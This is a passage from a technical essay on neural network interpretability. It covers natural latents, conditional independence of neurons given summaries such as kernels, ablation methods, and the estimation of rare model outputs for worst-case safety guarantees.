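The exact case has a short proof. Redundancy means that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. At any fixed value of $\Lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so $\Lambda'$ is constant once we know $\Lambda$.

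Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is also redundant, Bob's latent determines it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as a latent, since each is constant given itself and therefore independent of the other. So Alice can be sure of a translation only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent. The argument requires Alice's latent to satisfy mediation. Otherwise, as a commenter noted in the online discussion of *Natural latents*, a constant would qualify, because every latent determines a constant.

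### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. Wentworth and Lorell use the first batch's majority result as the redundant latent. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, except when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the majority is then uncertain by up to one bit. The exact average uncertainty is 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

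The majority is a poor mediator because it explains only about one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The table compares it with three other summaries. To measure redundancy, the table gives the most information about the summary that either batch can add once the other is known. This measure also works for the bias, even though infinitely many of its digits can never be recovered.

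| Summary | Dependence left between the batches (bits) | Most that one batch adds about the summary (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| The coin's bias | 0 | 0.5 |
| First batch's share of heads, in steps of one tenth | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Majority in the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 |

Knowing the exact total count raises the dependence between the two batches from 3.9 bits with no summary to 5.1, because anyone who knows the total can subtract one batch's count to get the other's. The same effect makes neurons slightly dependent given their exact average. A useful summary of a layer must therefore be less precise than the exact average of all its neurons.

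Longer batches wouldn't remove the half bit in the second row. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) explains that a second batch doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimated bias, which is worth half a bit however much data we already have. The same work derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two parts:

$$I(\Lambda;X_1\mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2\mid X_1) = I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

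The left side is the sum of the two redundancy errors. The right side is the information in the latent beyond what the parts share, plus the dependence between the parts that the latent doesn't explain. Together, the batches carry about 4.9 bits about the bias but share only 3.9, so the two redundancy errors add up to one bit, half a bit for each batch.

We can reduce the redundancy error by accepting some mediation error. For two normally distributed parts with correlation $\rho$, suppose we allow a correlation $r$ to remain given the latent. The smallest possible redundancy error for each part is then

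$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+r}.$$

When $\rho$ is close to 1, this is half a bit for $r = 0$. The best balance is at $r = \tfrac12$, where both errors are about 0.21 bits.

Exact natural latents almost never exist in noisy data. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) gives the example of two parts that hold copies of the same fair coin flip. The flip is an exact natural latent. If an unrelated flip replaces one of the copies 1% of the time, the parts still share 0.955 bits, but they no longer have an exact natural latent with any content, because neither part determines the other with certainty.

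The third row of the table is a rounded version of the second, and an observer could write it down. *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural* (2025) announced a proof that two variables with a noisy natural latent, like the bias, always have one that we can determine from the data, with comparable errors. One step turned out to be invalid, and a year later *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gave a new proof.

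### Groups of neurons as the parts

A single neuron can't reveal a layer's kernel, just as a single flip can't reveal a coin's bias, so the parts have to be large groups of neurons. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a similar example with dogs. No single dog reveals the general statistical properties of dogs, but two random sets of 1,000 or more dogs give similar estimates of them, so those properties can be a natural latent between the sets.

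Kernels suit this approach because each entry is an average over neurons. An entry estimated from a random half of a layer has an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. With 2,048 of 4,096 neurons, the error is about 2.2% of the spread of a single neuron's contribution. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call this "benign subsampling". Neuroscientists who follow an animal's learning over many days often lose track of individual neurons, but they only need a large enough group each day to measure a kernel. However, the neurons must be close to exchangeable, and nobody knows how few are enough to predict how well a network performs as it learns.

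Mediation is harder to establish for groups this large. Over seeds, propagation of chaos covers only a fixed number of neurons, but half a layer grows with the layer's width. In the toy two-layer network, training makes the average of all the neurons equal the target exactly, so one half's average determines the other's. Smaller groups avoid this problem. Two groups that each contain 5% of that network's neurons have averages with a correlation of only $-0.05$, and the averages share 0.002 bits. In a layer of 4,096, such a group has about 205 neurons and estimates a kernel entry with an error of 7% of a single neuron's spread. The groups therefore have to be large enough to estimate the summary but small compared with the layer.

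The latent must also vary between runs to be informative. If every run uses the same data and training rule, a very wide network has the same kernels in every run. A constant satisfies both conditions trivially, because there is nothing to recover. At finite width, the kernels vary between runs by about $1/\sqrt N$, but the error in estimating them from half a layer is about the same size.

A summary can therefore make the parts exactly independent and still be a poor natural latent. In the Curie–Weiss magnet at $\beta = 0.5$, all 1,000 units are exactly independent given the number $y$. But the two halves share only 0.085 bits of information, and each half adds 0.21 bits about $y$ once the other is known. Making the system larger doesn't help, because the variation in $y$ shrinks as fast as the error in estimating it.

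At $\beta = 1.5$, the system has two states, and the label of the state is a very good natural latent. We can infer the label almost with certainty from either half, and once we know it, the halves share only about 0.045 bits of information. The equivalent in a neural network would be the kind of solution a training run found. A kernel can also be an informative latent for an observer who doesn't know which data or training settings produced the network. That observer is like Carol, whose coin could have any bias.

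### Specialised neurons and long summaries

A specialised neuron breaks redundancy because a group that doesn't include it may contain no information about what it does. This matters less when more neurons share the job. A random half of the layer leaves out a single neuron 50% of the time, but it leaves out all of a set of ten only about 0.1% of the time. A random 5% of the layer, the group size we needed for mediation, leaves out all ten about 60% of the time.

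If every run produces the same specialised roles, an observer who has studied other runs already knows them and has nothing to recover. But if a role varies between runs and only one or two neurons carry it, the theorem doesn't guarantee that another researcher's summary will include it. The network may still depend on that role, so a summary that contains only natural latents could leave out something essential to the output.

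A kernel can also have more entries than the layer has weights, which makes it hard to call the kernel a concept. The redundancy error grows with the summary's length too. When the groups are large enough to estimate every number in the summary, doubling the data adds about half a bit of information per number, so a summary with 71 free numbers, like the one for the recurrent networks with two populations, would have an error of about 35 bits.

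The theory of natural latents suggests how to shorten such a summary. According to *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents*, the best approximate latent for two normally distributed groups keeps the directions along which the groups are strongly correlated and ignores the weak ones. As we allow more error, it drops directions one at a time. We could use this rule to select directions from a kernel by how strongly separate groups of neurons are correlated along them. But the result depends on normal distributions, which, according to the same introduction, don't describe the world even approximately.

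Kernels also depend on a particular dataset, since each entry refers to a pair of inputs. Two researchers with different photographs would have different kernels and no obvious way to match their entries. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves a theorem that could help. If a latent over a mixture of several distributions stays natural when the proportions of the mixture change, it is also natural for each distribution separately. The paper's motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car.

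For networks, we could mix training runs on different datasets and look for a summary that works whatever the proportions of the mix. The table of entries would probably fail this test. The strengths of the 56 frequencies in modular addition are a better candidate, because they mean the same thing whichever sums the network saw in training.

### Observers who nearly agree

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement isn't enough. Suppose $X_1$ is a random message of a million bits. Alice is almost certain that $X_2$ is a copy of it, while Bob is almost certain that $X_2$ is unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. By the usual measure, their distributions differ by only about 50 bits. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message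 and Bob's is empty, and both latents have tiny errors.

One reply is that 50 bits is a lot of evidence, and that much evidence can reasonably change someone's concepts. Another is to assume that both observers are learning about one true distribution. This seems fair for researchers who can both run the same training procedure as often as they like. It is less plausible for a human and a network that have learned about the world from different data.

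### Concepts in the data and concepts in the network

A sceptic could argue that mean-field theory has little to do with concepts. Its equations turn a distribution of data into a distribution of neurons, whether the data are photographs or random noise. Any meaningful structure in the result must have been in the data already, and we would still have to understand the data to recognise it. One can reply that this dependence on data is useful, because if a theory of natural latents could predict which concepts a dataset contains, mean-field theory could predict what they become inside a network.

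Modular addition supports both views. The frequencies come from the symmetry of the task rather than the theory of the network, but the mean-field equations predict how much data the network needs before its neurons learn them. So the theory helps explain which structures a network learns and when, but finding those structures in the data is a separate problem.

The kind of randomness matters even more. In Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the parts are usually pieces of the world. Small patches of a photograph of a bicycle each reveal its colour, so colour is redundant across the patches. A network's kernels, however, don't change with the photograph, so they can't represent the colour of a particular bicycle. A natural latent over seeds would therefore let two researchers translate between their descriptions of a type of network, but not translate the network's concepts into human ones.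 In the discussion of *Natural latents*, a coauthor wrote that anyone who applies the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence.

For concepts, we need a latent variable that varies across inputs. The earlier layer whose neurons respond to brightness and contrast has one. Two separate groups of 500 neurons from that layer are independent given the photograph's brightness and contrast, and we can estimate both quantities from either group with errors of about 5% of their spread. The groups share about 7.6 bits, and each adds only about one bit of information about the two quantities to what the other provides. But we built that layer to behave this way. To test whether a trained layer does, we would have to estimate the summary separately from two groups of its neurons and compare the estimates on fresh inputs.

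## Would this structure let us interpret a network one part at a time?

Suppose a network has 20 parts, and each can behave in 10 ways. A complete table of their joint behaviour needs a probability for each of $10^{20}$ combinations, which is too many to measure. But if the parts are independent given a summary with 100 possible states, we can describe each part separately by listing how likely each of its 10 behaviours is in each state. This takes $20 \times 10 \times 100 = 20{,}000$ probabilities for the whole network, plus 100 for how often each state occurs.

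The saving is this large only if the summary is short. Two numbers recorded at ten levels each have 100 joint states, and every further number makes the tables ten times longer. With 18 numbers, the separate tables would have $2 \times 10^{20}$ entries, more than the joint table. A simple rule for how each part responds can avoid this growth. In the low-rank recurrent networks of Beiran and colleagues, each neuron responds to a weighted sum of the collective variables, so 18 variables require only 18 weights per neuron.

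We would still have to understand the summary. Knowing that part 7 is usually active when the summary is in state 37 isn't much use if we don't know what state 37 represents. If the summary is a natural latent, other researchers could translate it into their own terms, but somebody still has to work out what it means.

We also need to know how the parts produce the summary. In general, a table of this mapping would again have $10^{20}$ rows. Mean-field theories avoid this problem because their summaries are averages. If each of two summary numbers is a sum of contributions from the parts, we need only $20 \times 10 \times 2 = 400$ contributions.

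All this requires independence across inputs within the network we want to interpret. Independence across seeds can help us learn which kinds of neurons training tends to produce, but not which kind each neuron in our network is.

### What to remove and what to replace

Researchers often test a neuron's function by ablating it, which means setting its activation to zero or its average. If 1,000 neurons share a job, ablating one of them changes their combined contribution by about 0.1%. A researcher who ablated all 1,000 one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. The useful things to study in such a network are the jobs, the populations of neurons that do them, or the directions in activation space along which those neurons act together.

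If neurons are specialised, ablating one can remove a whole step of the computation. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks trained on simple tasks, includes an example. This network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It reads the numbers one at a time. Neuron 2 approximately stores the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 stores how far the latest number exceeds it. At least three other neurons build on these two, so removing neuron 2 would disrupt all of them.

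We can look for specialised neurons by ablating a random half of a population and doubling the outgoing weights of the rest. For 1,000 interchangeable neurons, this changes their average contribution by about 3% of the standard deviation of a single neuron's contribution. If the output occasionally changes much more, depending on which half we remove, the population probably contains specialised neurons.

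Ablating an entire population creates a different problem, because it may push the summary to a value that never occurs on real inputs. Our tables don't cover that value, and the later parts may respond to it strangely. Replacing activations with those from another input, as Huang and Hahn did with their subspaces, is often better. We can copy a specialised neuron's activation alone, but for a population we should copy the activity of all its neurons, or their activity along one direction.

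Replacement also lets us test directly whether the network relies on dependence between neurons. We shuffle each neuron's activations separately among inputs with nearly the same summary, as in the earlier control, and run the rest of the network on the result. If the output barely changes, the network doesn't need any coordination between neurons beyond what the summary accounts for. A network of specialised neurons could pass this test, because each neuron keeps its own role.

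### Estimates that start from independence

We can also use independence as a first guess and correct it later. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this the presumption of independence. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y],$$

and revise the estimate if we discover a connection.

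Their main example is pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so we should expect about $N/\ln^2 N$ such pairs. The known corrections raise this estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. We can't tell from the original calculation that we have overlooked a connection.

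A global summary is a connection of this kind. Once we find one, we can replace the first guess with the average of $\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s]$ over the values of $s$. For the parts $x_i = 0.6\,s + \varepsilon_i$ from the start, this changes the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]$ from 0 to the exact value, 0.36.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied a more systematic version to fully connected networks with random weights. They aimed to calculate a particular network's average output over random inputs without running it on any of them. The randomness is therefore in the inputs, unlike in most infinite-width theory, where it is in the weights.

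The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, from the means (order 1) and covariances (order 2) up to some order $K$. The squared error falls as $1/N^K$ as the width $N$ increases. For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the best version needs about $1/N$ as much computation as sampling.

In networks of width 256, the best versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. They were especially good at estimating small probabilities. In one test with four hidden layers, the algorithm used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, and it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error of under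 30%. That many samples would almost never include such an event.

This success doesn't carry over to trained networks. Training can create strong dependence among particular groups of three or more neurons, as in the earlier example where $x_3 = x_1x_2$. An algorithm that tracked only means and covariances would treat those three variables as independent. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the algorithm extra advice about which dependencies to track and updating this advice at every training step, but nobody has yet shown how to do this in general.

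*Competing with sampling* sets out the Alignment Research Center's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every network should have an explanation of its structure that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation must be no longer than a constant multiple of the network's list of parameters, and the algorithm must reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. A more practical version also requires that we can build the explanation during training, using an amount of computation comparable to the training itself.

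There is little evidence so far for trained networks. The centre reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. In *AlgZoo*, its researchers more or less fully understood a network with 32 parameters. In the 432-parameter network, they identified the roles of five of the 16 neurons, but most of the others were more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't turn these findings into an estimate of accuracy that matched sampling.

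In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. The director thinks good explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is more likely than not to be much harder than training a network to produce the behaviour.

### Rare failures that happen together

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of why independence would be valuable for safety. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. We can estimate this from about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about $10^{18}$.

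Now suppose that one input in a billion triggers all three conditions at once. The probability of catastrophe is then about $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. This common cause accounts for only 0.1% of the cases in which each condition holds, and it gives each pair of conditions a correlation of about 0.001. We would need about a billion samples to expect to see one such input. We can therefore learn almost nothing about rare joint failures from independence that holds on average.

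The finite version of de Finetti's theorem doesn't help either. For ten neurons in a layer of 4,096, its bound is 0.011, so an event could have a true probability of 0.011 even if the mixture of independent draws gives it a probability of $10^{-18}$.

Conditional independence does help if the common cause is part of the summary. Let $p_i(s)$ be the probability of condition $i$ when the summary is $s$. If the conditions are independent given the summary, the probability of catastrophe is exactly

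$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,p_3(s)\big].$$

The average includes the rare state in which all three probabilities are 1, so the formula gives the right answer. We could then search for dangerous states of the summary instead of dangerous combinations of parts. But a table based on a few million inputs would probably not include a state that occurs once in a billion. We would also have to know that the conditions remain independent in unusual states, which tests on ordinary inputs can't establish. And someone trying to make the system fail can make a rare state common.

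Assuming independence can also lead us to overestimate a risk. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often small transformers output particular words or pieces of words, with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. One method splits a model's final activations into two uncorrelated components, then pairs every first component with every second component as if they were independent. About 65,000 real inputs then give over four billion artificial combinations. This method beat ordinary sampling but tended to do worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely and corrects for the search.

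*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the remaining dependence between the components mainly made the method overestimate the probabilities of rare outputs. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose an intensity $r$ is equally likely to be 1 or 10. A target word has a score of $+r$ or $-r$ with equal probability, and its rival has a score of $2r$. The two scores are uncorrelated, and the target never wins. But if we pair target and rival scores drawn from different inputs, a target score of 10 is sometimes paired with a rival score of 2, and the target appears to win one time in eight.

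Parulekar and Liu's alternative breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps and estimates the probability of each step given the one before. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than the independence method in one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in two-layer models. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the independence method could do better because it erred towards overestimates. We can't count on this in general, because a common cause pushes the independence method towards underestimates.

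### Scale-aware interpretability

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme aimed at stronger guarantees, borrowing from renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at successively coarser scales. In a magnet, for example, they can replace each block of atoms with its overall magnetic direction, work out how the blocks affect one another, and then group the blocks into larger ones. With each step, some details matter less and others matter more.

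A neural network has no obvious equivalent of distance, so researchers must first find a suitable scale. One candidate is the size of a kernel's eigenvalues. Another is the level of detail in a sparse autoencoder, where a feature for scientists may split into features for Einstein and Turing as the dictionary grows.

Greenspan and colleagues' central aim is "hierarchical conditional independence", which means that once we know the coarse variables, the finer details should have little further effect on the large-scale behaviour. This would replace the one global summary with a series of summaries at different levels of detail, which could help where one summary for the whole network is too crude. Ideally, it would also let us guarantee that disturbing only the discarded details cannot change a chosen behaviour by more than some small amount.

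So far this is mostly a plan. Greenspan and colleagues propose a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for studying real networks, but leave developing both to future work. They expect rigorous results in toy models first and acknowledge that guarantees may weaken in realistic ones. They also warn that some details that seem to become irrelevant at coarser scales can still decisively affect large-scale behaviour.

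They say in a footnote that the bound they think they can reasonably achieve is probabilistic. This matters for worst-case safety, because a bound that fails on one input in a million does not rule out a shared failure with probability $10^{-9}$.

Vaintrob and Hänni's subsampling theorem comes closer to the worst case in one respect, because it covers every possible input. But it compares two networks and doesn't bound the effect of disturbing one network's discarded directions.

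Greenspan and colleagues suggest checking the guarantee by disturbing a network along directions that seem irrelevant. Random disturbances would be a weak test, because in a space of 4,000 such directions, a random disturbance typically has only about 1/63 of its length along any one of them. If a single direction is dangerous, we would underestimate its effect by a factor of about 63, assuming the effect is proportional to the size of the disturbance. The test should instead search for the most harmful disturbance.

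### How far can we trust infinite-width theory?

Much of the case for independent neurons comes from theories of infinitely wide networks, and some researchers doubt that these theories are much use. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* describes how one sceptic changed position. The sceptic had doubted the theories largely because the best-known limit is the lazy one, in which networks don't learn features, but reconsidered after reading more about mean-field limits and the related work that led to μP, the scaling rule that lets researchers tune a small network and use the same settings for a large one.

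This is a practical success, but it mainly supports the claim that certain averages behave consistently as networks grow. When a reader doubted that μP would lead to any understanding relevant to safety, the author agreed that this was probably not its main use. The author still considers a full theory of why trained networks generalise, and which features they learn, "far from established".

Depth alone may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because practical networks can also be very wide. For random networks, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method is at most a constant times $(L/N)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. A network with 100 layers of width 10,000 has a ratio $L/N$ of 0.01, which is lower than the 0.03 of the eight-layer networks they tested. But the conjecture doesn't cover trained networks, and the existing bounds for trained deep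 networks get much worse with depth.

Another objection is that companies usually train large models with Adam or similar methods, while many of the proofs assume gradient descent or Bayesian sampling. This may be a smaller problem for independence than for the choice of summary. Adam adjusts each weight's update using that weight's own past gradients, so in a two-layer network, a neuron's path still depends on the other neurons only through the shared error. Shrinking all the updates whenever the total gradient is too large adds one more number to the summary at each step. But the values of the summary can change a lot. Tsuchida and colleagues found that Adam produced very different kernels from gradient descent.

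Long training is harder to dismiss, because we usually want to interpret a network after training. Many of the bounds on dependence between neurons grow quickly with training time, and Vyas and colleagues found that, on harder tasks, the agreement between networks of different widths broke down later in training. It is therefore safer to use the theory to choose what kind of summary to look for, then measure the summary's values and test for independence in the trained network itself.
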